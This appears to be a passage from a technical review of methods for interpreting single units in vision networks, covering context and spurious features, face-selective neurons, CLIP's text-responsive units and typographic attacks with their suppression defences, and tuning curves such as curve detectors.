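Context may affect a network's class output without affecting its earlier units. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer that determines its answer from a class token, which collects information from all image patches. In some images the model misclassified, many patches still favoured the correct class. A measure of how close the class token was to that class fell from about 48 to 23 percent in the last layer, even as the evidence in the patches grew stronger. A bluebird feature in the patches could therefore respond normally to a bluebird in a kitchen even when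 the model fails to classify the image as a bluebird.

### Salient ImageNet

Recombination tests a scene that we already suspect. Singla and Feizi developed Salient ImageNet to find units that respond to context in the first place. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means training on images altered to mislead the network. Units in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class $i$, they ranked the 2,048 units in the layer before the class outputs by importance:

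$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average activation of unit $j$ on training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight from the unit to the output for that class. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds an average of 1 to the class score.

They took the five most important units for each of 232 classes, 1,160 pairs in all, and showed each pair to five crowd workers. The workers saw the class's definition and some examples, along with three kinds of evidence about the unit:

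- the five images of the predicted class that activated it most
- activation maps of where it responded in those images
- feature attacks, which are versions of the images altered to raise its activation

The feature attacks help when a map covers two things. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the attack amplified the wires.

The workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class. Of the class-unit pairs, 160 were spurious and the other 1,000 counted as core. In 93 classes, at least one of the five units was spurious, and all five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

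To check that the verdicts held for more than five images, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images in the class that most strongly activated each spurious unit. New workers compared the top five of these images with the bottom five, and for 152 of the 160 pairs, most workers agreed that the maps showed the same thing.

This is better evidence that the maps are consistent than that the verdicts are correct. If every picture of a duck shows it on water, the map can highlight the water in all 65 images even if the unit also depends on the duck.

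Singla and Feizi then tested how much other networks rely on the marked regions. For an image $x$ and an activation map $m$ with values between 0 and 1, they added random noise $z$ where the map was high:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The experiment added noise to image regions to avoid the problems that black patches cause. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the content remained recognisable. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4 percent of the clean images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

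In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region did at least 20 percent more harm than noise on some core region. This comparison is lenient because it can compare the most harmful spurious region with the least harmful core one. When Singla and Feizi averaged over classes, noise on core and spurious regions did similar harm in all four networks they tested.

These tests measured accuracy in networks other than the one whose units the workers had judged. To test the unit itself, we would add the noise and record the unit's activation. If noise on the water halves the activation and the same amount of noise on the duck barely changes it, the verdict of "spurious" has much better support.

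### From noise to natural photographs

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* extended the classification of units as core or spurious to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found at least one spurious unit for 357 of them. In its new validation study, the maps consistently highlighted the same visual feature for 96.5 percent of core class-unit pairs but only 86.8 percent of spurious ones, so judgments that a unit responds to context are less reliable.

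One unit in this larger set probably responds to mountains. The workers judged it spurious for alpine ibex, ski and marmot, but core for mountain, valley and volcano. "Spurious" therefore describes a unit's relation to a class. A unit that responds to mountains is working correctly if its label is "mountain", and is a problem only when the network uses it to recognise an ibex.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, objected that corrupting part of an image makes it unlike anything the network was trained on. They used unaltered photographs instead and ranked those in each class by the average activation of the class's spurious units:

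$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

$S(c)$ is the set of spurious units for class $c$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $i$'s activation within the class. Otters in rippling water rank near the top of their class, and otters on land rank near the bottom. All 89 networks that Wang and colleagues tested were less accurate on the low-ranking images overall. In some classes, accuracy was lower on the high-ranking images, often because they had the wrong label or contained several objects.

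The noise test and the ranking give conflicting results for adversarially trained networks. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* reports that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious regions, while Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had the least bias. Results for a single unit could depend just as much on the choice of test.

Natural photographs avoid editing artefacts but don't isolate the effect of context. An otter on land probably also has drier fur and more visible legs than one in the water. If a unit labelled "otter" responds weakly to otters on land, pasting one of those otters into a river scene would show whether the missing water is the reason.

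### Letting the unit guide the edit

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, let the unit's own activation determine how to change a photograph. They used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by gradually removing noise, and proceeded as follows:

1. Find the starting noise and the model inputs that reproduce a real photograph $\hat{x}$.
2. Adjust these inputs to raise or lower the activation of one unit.
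3. Penalise changes to the main object, so that most of the change happens in its surroundings.

In simplified form, they looked for the image $x$ that maximises

$$\pm\, a(x) - \lambda\,\lVert S \odot (x - \hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $S$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The plus sign raises the activation and the minus sign lowers it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

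They applied this to units from Salient ImageNet. For a unit that workers had judged spurious for "fiddler crab", raising the activation made the background sandier and lowering it removed the sand. Changing the activation of a unit for "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. The network's confidence in the class also changed greatly, although the animal changed very little. Feature attacks had produced higher activations, but mostly by adding artificial patterns.

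The workers in the crab study only had to decide whether the unit responded to the crab, another object or the background. The edited pictures suggest what in the background matters. They are also better evidence than a map of where the unit responds, because the unit's activation changed along with the picture.

Results from changing the background don't prove that the unit responds to sand itself. Adding sand also changes the background's colour, brightness and fine texture, and the unit might respond to only one of these. The image generator also has its own associations, so it may add sand to a picture of a crab even when the unit would have responded just as well to brown gravel.

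Another limitation is that the penalty discourages changes to the crab, so the edit will change the background even if the unit responds more strongly to claws than to sand. To compare the two, we would put the crab on sand, gravel and grass of matched colour, and also show each surface without the crab.

Augustin and colleagues thought the changes in confidence strongly suggested that sand could make the network label a picture "fiddler crab" with no crab present. Their pictures do not show this directly, because the crab was still in them. A separate experiment with weighted combinations of units came closer to showing such an effect. When the researchers raised one such combination for "great white shark" in a picture of a fireboat, the water surface changed and the network labelled the picture "great white shark", although the boat was still visible and there was no shark.

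### Face neurons that respond above a body

Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, found that context strongly affected neurons that appeared almost unaffected by it in standard tests. They recorded from two face-selective areas in macaques, the middle lateral area (ML) in two monkeys and the posterior lateral area (PL) in one. Each electrode array had 28 to 32 responsive sites.

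The researchers first showed single objects in the small region of the visual field where the neurons responded most. The sites' average selectivity for faces over bodies, calculated with the CCMAS formula, was 0.77 in one monkey's ML and 0.60 in the other's. A value of 0.60 means that faces produced four times the response that bodies did, so by this test the neurons were strongly selective for faces.

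The researchers then showed whole scenes while the monkey looked at a fixed point. They moved each picture around so that a different part of it fell on the neurons' preferred region each time, and recorded the response to every part. The six experiments had these results in ML:

| Images | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People whose faces were hidden behind objects | 12 for monkey 1, 10 for monkey 2 | Stronger response to the hidden face than to the rest of the picture |
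| People wearing masks, baskets or paper bags | 10 and 11 | Stronger response to the covered face than to the rest of the picture |
| One object twice in a picture, above a body and elsewhere | 8 and 15 | Stronger response to the object above the body |
| A face, face-shaped noise, a face outline or an object, with and without a body | 7 individuals, 56 images | The body increased the response to all except the real face |
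| Bodies with and without heads, at eight angles | 8 individuals, 64 images | Strongest response when the head, or the place where it should be, was in the preferred region |
| Upright and inverted bodies with a face or face-shaped noise | 7 individuals, 28 images | Small, brief difference for faces, large and lasting one for noise |

In the fourth experiment, the unrelated objects produced a response only when they were above a body. In the fifth, the best position moved as the body rotated, so the neurons were not simply responding to anything body-shaped below their preferred region. The feet of a headless body also produced some response, perhaps because feet, like a head, are at the end of a body.

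Arcaro and colleagues thought it unlikely that a visible bit of neck or hair could explain the responses to hidden faces, because similar features elsewhere in the pictures had little effect. Most of their results are averages over all the sites in an array, though the main effects also appeared at individual sites.

The neurons' response to a hidden face became distinguishable from their response to the rest of the picture at 119 milliseconds in one monkey and 139 in the other, compared with 92 and 97 for a visible face. PL also responded to hidden faces, but its responses to masked faces and to objects above bodies were not significantly stronger than its responses to the comparison regions.

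Recordings from the human brain show a similar dependence on arrangement. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The bottom-up and top-down processing of faces in the human occipitotemporal cortex*, showed people images of bodies whose faces had no visible features. Three face-selective areas responded more to these images than to objects. When the body parts were in the wrong arrangement, only one of the three areas still responded more than it did to objects, and it did so late.

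Context can also lower a response. In *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus*, Zafirova and Vogels (2025) measured how neurons in two nearby regions responded to a monkey's head, its headless body and the whole animal. The response to the whole animal was usually smaller than the sum of the responses to the head and body. A few neurons responded to the head or the body alone but not to the two together, so we cannot predict the response to an object in context by adding up the responses from separate tests.

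Arcaro and colleagues also compared AlexNet's responses to faces and headless bodies. The activation patterns became increasingly similar in the deep layers, but not when the researchers shuffled the network's weights. Training on ordinary photographs can therefore make a network respond similarly to things that appear together. But this comparison used isolated objects and whole-layer activations, so it does not show that any AlexNet unit responds to the space above a body.

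Tests of a vision unit should include unclear objects. A clear bluebird may already activate the unit to its maximum, so the scene will appear to have no effect. Blurring the bird or hiding half of it behind a leaf would leave room for the scene to raise the response.

### When context is a fault and when it is evidence

On one view, a bluebird unit should respond only to bluebirds, so any response to an empty branch is a fault, because it will mislead us as soon as branches and bluebirds stop appearing together. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* mentions a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise particular hospitals, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. The network generalised poorly to new hospitals.

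On the other view, context is information that a network should use when the object is hard to see. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* gives the example of a burning match, where the glare can hide the matchstick completely but the flame is good evidence that there is one. Xiao and colleagues note that people also use backgrounds, and may need them when an object is blurred.

The scene ought to matter more when the object is hard to see. Suppose 1 in 100 photographs shows a bluebird, and a blurry shape is 10 times as likely to appear in a photograph with a bluebird as in one without. The odds of a bluebird given the shape are then 10 to 99, a probability of 9 percent. If the surrounding woodland is also 5 times as likely with a bluebird, and the two cues are independent, the odds rise to 50 to 99, or 34 percent. A clear view of the bird might be 100,000 times as likely with a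 bluebird. The probability would then be above 99 percent even in a kitchen, if that scene were 5 times as likely without a bluebird as with one.

A unit that uses context well should therefore respond more to a half-hidden bird in a wood than in a kitchen, respond about equally to a clearly visible bird in both, and respond little, if at all, when the branch is plainly empty. The unit at the start of this section fails the last two of these tests. It loses 0.35 of its response when a clearly visible bird is placed in an unusual scene, and it responds at 0.30 to a usual scene with no bird.

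The face neurons are harder to judge. Adding a body did not increase their response when the face was clear, and they responded to faces hidden behind baskets and paper bags. But they also responded when unrelated objects were pasted over the face, and even to the empty space above a body. If "face" means that a face is visible, the label is wrong for these images. Arcaro and colleagues attribute the responses to a lifetime of usually seeing bodies with faces. Outside the laboratory, a monkey almost never sees a body with another object in place of its head, so the neurons' response would rarely mislead it.

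## Adding and removing written words

Photographs often contain the name of the object they show, in a caption or on a shop sign or product label. Unlike a branch or a patch of sky, a name refers to the object, so it may be useful for a network to respond to both the object and its name. To test whether a unit does this, we add words to photographs, show words without any object, and remove words already in the photographs.

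### Why a unit might respond to a name

CLIP learns by matching images to their captions. The caption of a photographed shop sign often repeats the words on the sign, so units that respond to those words help CLIP find the right match. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace both CLIP's object recognition and its text reading to this training objective.

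A classifier trained only on images and category labels never sees a caption, but it can still learn that a pattern of strokes tends to accompany a category. A photographer's watermark can become a shortcut cue this way. Medical images carry similar marks. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) give the example of the letter "R" on X-rays, which is common in the images used to train medical networks.

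### The test images

Five kinds of image separate the main possibilities. This table gives invented results for four units, as fractions of each unit's response to field-guide pictures that show a bluebird with its name printed underneath:

| Image | Bird unit | Name unit | Lettering unit | Bird-or-name unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird alone | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| "bluebird" alone | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
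| Bluebird with "toaster" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Bluebird with a nonsense word | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Bluebird with a blank tag | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

If only the bluebird pictures in a dataset have captions, all four units will look like bluebird units. Testing with images of the bird alone and the name alone distinguishes the bird unit from the others, but the name unit and the lettering unit respond identically to both images. The nonsense word separates these two, because only the lettering unit responds to writing other than the name.

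The bird-or-name unit's response to a bird picture falls from 0.90 to 0.85 with a blank tag, which covers part of the picture and adds edges. Putting nonsense letters on the tag lowers the response to 0.80, and changing them to "toaster" lowers it to 0.55. The last drop is due to the particular word, though we should try several other names in case "toaster" is unusual. We should also show a nonsense word with no bird, since a unit might respond to any dark marks on a plain background.

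The nonsense word should resemble the name as closely as possible. "Blidbure" has the same letters as "bluebird" but does not contain "blue" or "bird", either of which might activate the unit by itself. All the words should have the same font, size, position and ink colour, which should not be blue.

A word added to an image can cover part of the object. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this by putting words in the margins of the images they used to study CLIP's internal parts. For a separate set of test images, they used an image editor to add more realistic text, such as neon signs and engraved plates. The edits noticeably changed a median of 11.5 percent of the pixels, and the editor sometimes misspelled words. A text-recognition program can check the spelling, preferably at the resolution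 the network receives.

We can remove words from ordinary photographs with a procedure that Hufe and colleagues tested as a defence against misleading text. They ran a text detector on each image and blurred every region it found. This raised the accuracy of their smallest CLIP model from 46.9 to 68.5 percent on images with a wrong category name added, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 0.3 points in any of their five models. To test a unit, we would blur the text in its top images and compare the result with blurring an equally large region without text. A large difference would mean that the text contributed to the responses that gave the unit its label.

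### Multimodal neurons

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) discovered units in CLIP that respond both to an object and to its written name. The best-known is neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version of CLIP. According to the paper, it responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the text "spider". By contrast, a face unit in the older GoogLeNet responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

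Goh and colleagues compared neuron 244 with a neuron that researchers had recorded in the human brain. The human neuron responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, notes that the human neuron did not respond to other names, so it was not simply detecting text. Goh and colleagues also examined how CLIP's neurons responded to images of dictionary words, which extends the comparison with "toaster" to a large vocabulary.

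Adding text to an image also changed what CLIP recognised. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a list of written category names and choosing the best match. When tested this way, it classified an apple with "iPod" written on it as an iPod. Goh and colleagues called such images typographic attacks and confirmed the effect with this method and with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. OpenAI adds that photographs of handwritten words can often fool the model.

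Liu and colleagues later measured the effect in five CLIP models using RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images containing misleading words. The models identified the object in 50 to 61 percent of the images and chose the written word in 31 to 46 percent.

### Which parts of CLIP carry the word

Hufe and colleagues looked for the parts of CLIP that pass information about written words to its class token. They took images from 100 ImageNet classes and added a wrong category name at a random place in each. At every layer, they trained one linear probe to identify the added word from the class token and another to identify the object. In all five models, the word probe was more than 99 percent accurate at the final layer. Its accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, while the object probe improved gradually.

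The probes show that the class token contains enough information to tell 100 words apart, but because a linear probe can combine small differences across many units, this does not show that any single unit responds to a word.

The accuracy of the word probe increased after attention layers, so Hufe and colleagues examined these layers' attention heads. A head copies information from the image patches to the class token, and its attention weights determine how much each patch contributes. With $A_j$ for the weight on patch $j$, the score for one image is the share of the head's attention to the patches that falls on text:

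$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} A_j}{\sum_j A_j}$$

They added up this score over 10,000 photographs with text at the bottom. A head that always attends to the bottom of an image would also score highly, so the score alone cannot identify a text head. They therefore tested the heads from highest score to lowest, and switched a head off only if doing so improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point, or after testing ten heads in a row without an improvement.

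Switching a head off meant setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The table gives accuracy before and after, in percent. The last column is for a separate test in which the model had to recognise a written word from a short list.

| Model | Heads switched off | Object, misleading text | Object, ordinary images | Written word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
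| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

These heads clearly matter for written words and much less for objects. Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using the same type of artificial text, but removing them also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three other sets of images with misleading words. CLIP must also get information about text from elsewhere, since the largest model still recognised more than half of the written words without these heads.

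One head in ViT-B responds to lettering in general. Its total attention to the image patches was higher when an image contained added text, and this separated images with added text from the originals with an AUC of 0.887. A distinct group of the supposedly text-free originals also had high attention, and many of these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. The AUC probably understates how well the head detects text, because these watermarked originals counted as errors.

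The same intervention could show how a name reaches a unit in the class token. Suppose switching off the text heads lowers the bird-or-name unit's response to the word "bluebird" from 0.80 to 0.10 but leaves its response to the bird at 0.90. The two cues would then reach the unit largely through different heads. Units in the patch tokens need a separate test, because the intervention does not remove text information from those tokens.

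### A particular word or any lettering

A head's attention weights show where it gets information, but not what that information is. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu and colleagues therefore combined attention with the content of each patch. They drew random directions in the space of a head's outputs, 16 for each dimension, and measured how strongly each patch pointed in each direction. If $V_j$ is this strength for patch $j$, the head's total output in that direction is $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$. The effect of slightly increasing the attention score of patch $j$, before the softmax that produces the weights, is

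$$A_j(V_j - F)$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a text patch with $V = 3$ and an object patch with $V = 1$. Then $F = 2$, and the effects are 0.5 for text and −0.5 for the object. More attention to the text would strengthen the output, and more attention to the object would weaken it. Liu and colleagues kept only the positive effects and calculated the share that came from text, after adjusting for the size of the text region. They averaged this share over directions and images to score each head.

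They chose the heads that scored at least one standard deviation above their layer's average, though for some models they could adjust this threshold using a calibration set. In these heads, they stopped the class token from receiving anything from the image patches. Average accuracy across the five models rose from 55 to 72 percent on RTA-100 and fell from 81.5 to 81.0 percent on ordinary images. The method from *Dyslexify* reached 67 percent on RTA-100 when given the same small amount of data for scoring heads.

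*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* uses trained features instead of the random directions. These resemble SAE features, but each belongs to a single head, so we can treat it as a unit and look at its top images. Some features responded to similar-looking objects, such as mallards or film cameras, and others to text on otherwise unrelated things, such as product labels, book covers and engraved plaques. One feature in another model responded to typewriter keys, keyboard keys and stamped metal, much like the lettering unit in the table.

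In a version of the nonsense-word and blank-tag tests, the researchers also filled the same margin with real words, scrambled letter shapes, a texture, a solid colour or nothing, and ranked the heads by their text scores each time. Scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking as real words in the smaller model, ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98), and a similar one in the larger ViT-H/14 (0.79). The scores therefore mainly identify heads that respond to writing, whether or not it is readable.

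The blank margin gave different results in the two models. The researchers correlated each ranking of heads with the accuracy they recovered by suppressing each head on its own. In ViT-H/14, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.39 for margins with writing but at most 0.18 for those without. In ViT-B/16, it was 0.57 for real words and still about 0.55 for blank and solid margins. The text heads in ViT-B/16 therefore overlap with heads that respond to borders in general, which a study without the blank margin would have missed.

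Individual features can still respond to particular words. When the researchers added one of 100 words to each of 2,500 images, 69 percent of the text features in one layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least five of their top ten images. In several layers of ViT-H/14, 49 to 78 percent did. If the words were assigned at random and the features ignored which word was added, only about 2 features in a million would do so. The features might be responding to a word's outline or a few of its letters, so the next test would change the font and capitalisation and add words with similar spellings.

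This experiment also showed a problem with using CLIP to judge what a unit's top images have in common. The researchers had identified text heads partly by checking whether the images that activated their features had low CLIP similarity. When the images had only five different words among them, the correlation between this measure and the effect of suppressing a head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. CLIP gave images with the same word high similarity scores even when they showed different things. The problem did not arise with DINOv2, an image network trained without text. CLIP-Dissect could mislabel units in a similar way, because a picture of the word "bluebird" can match the label "bluebird" without containing a bird.

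### Deleting text units from a classifier

The editing experiment in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* is a rare case of research that connects what seems to drive individual units with what the network decides. The researchers built a small dataset in which written words were a shortcut:

1. They took 1,000 training images from each of ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of them.
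2. They trained a ResNet18 on these images.
3. They tested it on 100 new images per class, each with a randomly chosen class name.
4. They used MILAN to describe 1,024 of the network's units and selected those whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter".
5. They deleted the selected units one by one, starting with those whose removal did the least harm on validation images without misleading text.

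MILAN described 300 units as text-related. The network's accuracy was 69.9 percent on images without the misleading names and 58.8 percent on images with them. Deleting 13 text-related units raised accuracy on the images with misleading names by 4.9 points, or 44 percent of the gap. When the researchers ordered all the units the same way but without using the descriptions, deletion raised accuracy by less than one point. The descriptions therefore helped the researchers find units that were causing errors.

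The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting. When they made that decision without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. Most of the gap remained in either case, so other units must also have carried information about the words, perhaps including some that responded to both words and objects.

MILAN based its descriptions of the deleted units on their top images, so the experiment did not directly test whether text drove them. A unit might have responded to anything unusual in the top-left corner. However, half of the training images in every class contained a name, so the presence of writing gave no information about the class. A unit that misled the network probably did so because its response depended on which name was there. We could check this by measuring the 13 units' responses to different names, nonsense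 words and blank tags, in the usual corner and elsewhere.

### Whether the label is wrong

A unit that responds to both a bluebird and the word "bluebird" could represent the concept, or it could be a faulty bird unit. OpenAI favours the first description for CLIP's multimodal neurons, which it says respond to the same concept in literal, symbolic and conceptual forms. This fits CLIP's training, because a picture of the word "spider" is likely to have a caption about spiders. Similarly, a human neuron responded to both Halle Berry's face and her name, and "Halle Berry" seems a better label for it than "face or lettering".

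One could argue that the unit is mislabelled, because people usually take a vision unit's label to mean something visible in the image, and an apple with "iPod" written on it is still an apple. The experiments on attention heads give this view only weak support. They show that researchers can suppress much of CLIP's response to words with little effect on its recognition of objects, so a multimodal neuron might combine two separate cues without representing anything more general. But any unit that recognises a thing in several forms has to combine different cues, and these may well arrive by different routes.

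Words with two meanings provide a better test. A unit for the bird called a crane should respond to the bird and to the word "crane", but not to a construction crane. If it responds equally to all three, the name probably connects them. The Spider-Man neuron is ambiguous because a spider and a man in a red and blue suit look very different and share a name, but the suit also has a spider on it.

We can also use a different name for the same thing, such as *Sialia*, the scientific name for bluebirds. If CLIP matches "Sialia" to photographs of bluebirds but the unit responds only to the word "bluebird", the unit's response depends on the familiar spelling. If the unit responds to both names, we have stronger evidence that it represents the concept of a bluebird.

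Even then, "bluebird" would be a risky label for some purposes. Someone searching a photo library might be glad to find a page about bluebirds, but a person counting birds at a garden feeder would not want the unit to respond to an empty feeder with "bluebird" painted on it. Both would know what to expect if the label were "bluebirds or their name".

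## Measuring exact tuning with parametric stimuli

Once a test has shown that a cue drives a unit, the next step is to change the cue gradually and record the response at each value. Comparing a blue bird with a grey one can show that colour matters to the bluebird unit, but not which blues activate it or how greenish a bird can be before the response falls. Researchers usually measure this with parametric stimuli, images that a program draws from a few numbers, such as an angle or a hue.

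### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one of these numbers while everything else in the image stays the same. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes tuning curves as a standard method in neuroscience that also works well on artificial networks. Three properties summarise a curve:

- The peak is the value that produces the strongest response.
- The width is usually the half-width at half maximum, the distance from the peak to the point where the response has fallen halfway to its baseline.
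- Invariance is how little the curve changes when some other property of the image changes.

Suppose a unit's response to a black line is 0.1 at most angles, rises to 0.9 at 30 degrees, and passes through 0.5 at 10 and 50 degrees. Its peak is at 30 degrees and its half-width is 20 degrees. If a red line gives the same curve, the unit is invariant to that change of colour. If the red line halves every response, the peak stays at 30 degrees, so only the unit's preference is invariant. Similarly, Tripp found that many units in AlexNet had similar preferences among shapes when the shapes were larger or smaller, but few preferred the same size for every shape.

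### Gratings

The simplest parametric stimulus is a grating, a pattern of blurred light and dark stripes. At position $(x, y)$, its brightness differs from the surrounding grey by

$$g(x,y) = c\,\cos\big(2\pi f(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta) + \phi\big)$$

The orientation $\theta$ sets the angle of the stripes, the frequency $f$ is the number of stripe cycles across the image, the phase $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways, and the contrast $c$ sets how much the light and dark stripes differ. Turning a grating by 180 degrees gives the same stripes, apart from a possible shift, so a sweep over orientation only has to cover 180 degrees.

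Testing stripes at only one phase can make a unit look less responsive than it is, because some units that respond to a light stripe in one place may not respond to a dark one there, while other units respond to both. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in the second layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) that detect an edge whichever side is darker. Each receives input from pairs of first-layer units that detect the same pattern with light and dark swapped. Testing several phases at every orientation shows which kind a unit is.

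Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, used gratings to test vision transformers. They faded the stripes towards the edges and combined 36 orientations, five frequencies and four phases, which makes 720 images. Their main units were SAE features, averaged over the image patches. For each feature, they took the root mean square of the responses over the four phases and kept the frequency at which the feature was most selective. They measured selectivity with the orientation selectivity index (OSI):

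$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)} \qquad\qquad \tilde r(\theta_k) = r(\theta_k) - \min_j r(\theta_j)$$

The formula subtracts the lowest response from each response $r(\theta_k)$ and treats the difference as the length of an arrow whose direction is twice the orientation, so 0 and 180 degrees count as the same. If only one orientation produces a response, the OSI is 1. If the unit responds equally at two orientations 90 degrees apart, the arrows cancel and the OSI is 0, even though the tuning curve has two clear peaks.

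Mohan and colleagues counted a feature as selective if its OSI was higher than at least about 95 percent of the values they got by repeatedly shuffling the orientation labels. They found selective features in every kind of transformer they tested, mostly in the early layers. Typical half-widths were 15 to 40 degrees, similar to those of V1 neurons. The training method mattered more than network size. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, kept the most selective features in its late layers, while AIMv2, which learns to predict each part of its input from the parts before it, lost them earliest.

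This definition of "selective" is lenient. Because the OSI subtracts the lowest response, a feature whose activation varies smoothly between 100 and 101 gets the same score as one that varies between 0 and 1. Reports of the OSI should therefore include the size of the change as a share of the unit's natural range. Some features would also pass by chance, because the test does not correct for the number of features. The SAEs may be unreliable too, since the researchers trained each one on only 256 photographs.

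A separate experiment compared trained and untrained networks using neurons from one CLIP model. Training increased the number of selective neurons in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep ones. But a linear readout of a whole layer recovered a grating's orientation almost perfectly at every depth. A deep layer can therefore contain precise information about orientation even when few of its neurons have a sharp tuning curve.

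### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough test of this kind concerns ten units in layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Curve Detectors* that each of these units detects curves facing a particular way, and they concentrated on unit 379. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so someone who saw only those images could have labelled it "clock".

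Cammarata first checked the label on photographs, sorting more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The images covered the unit's whole range of activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation) and images with no curve. Strong activations came mostly from curves. The most negative values, measured before the network sets negative values to zero, came from opposing curves. Some images he had labelled as having no curve also activated the unit, but when the researchers traced the activation back to the previous layer, they found faint curves in many of them.

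However, most of the images labelled as curves seemed to produce a weak response or none in the unit. Cammarata and colleagues thought this was at least partly due to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. After weighting each level of activation by how often it occurs, they estimated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the unit's total output. This is consistent with the label, but the remaining 45 percent could come from errors, noise or other cues.

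Photographs contain few clear curves and aren't labelled with orientation or radius, so the researchers wrote a program to draw curves of every orientation over a range of radii. Some of these simple drawings activated the unit 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. A value that high would essentially never occur in a normal distribution, but the unit's strong activations follow an exponential distribution, which makes extreme values less surprising.

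Plotting the response for every combination of orientation and radius showed that the unit responded to a wide range of radii, and to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter. This makes sense because a tighter curve of the same length contains more edge directions. An arc 30 pixels long turns through about 29 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, and 86 degrees if its radius is 20. An orientation sweep at only one radius would have given a half-width that did not apply to other radii.

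The researchers then tested other explanations for the response:

- **Colour and fill.** Changing the colour of the curves or filling them in made little difference.
- **Other shapes with the right orientation.** Angles made of two straight lines also activated the unit, most strongly when the angle came closest to the preferred curve. Rounding the corner raised the strongest response step by step, so the unit prefers curves to angles.
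- **An unrelated second cue.** Computer-generated images optimised to activate the unit always showed curves, even when the researchers required the images to differ from one another.

The label "curve detector" still fits the unit after these tests, with two qualifications. Barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the tuning is less smooth than the label suggests. The optimised images also contained short lines at right angles to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. The unit seems to respond slightly more when these lines are present, which a sweep over plain curves cannot show.

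In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, then built artificial curve units by hand on the same principles. These artificial units responded to the synthetic curves much as the real units did, across a range of radii and orientations.

### What one unit's curve leaves out

To compare the ten units, Cammarata and colleagues used a radial tuning curve, which plots orientation as the angle around a circle and response as the distance from its centre. The plot needs the full 360 degrees because a curved line looks different upside down. The responses of each unit in layer 3b formed a single petal, and together the petals covered most of the circle, with some gaps. In the two previous layers, many units also had a smaller petal on the opposite side, which the researchers called an echo.

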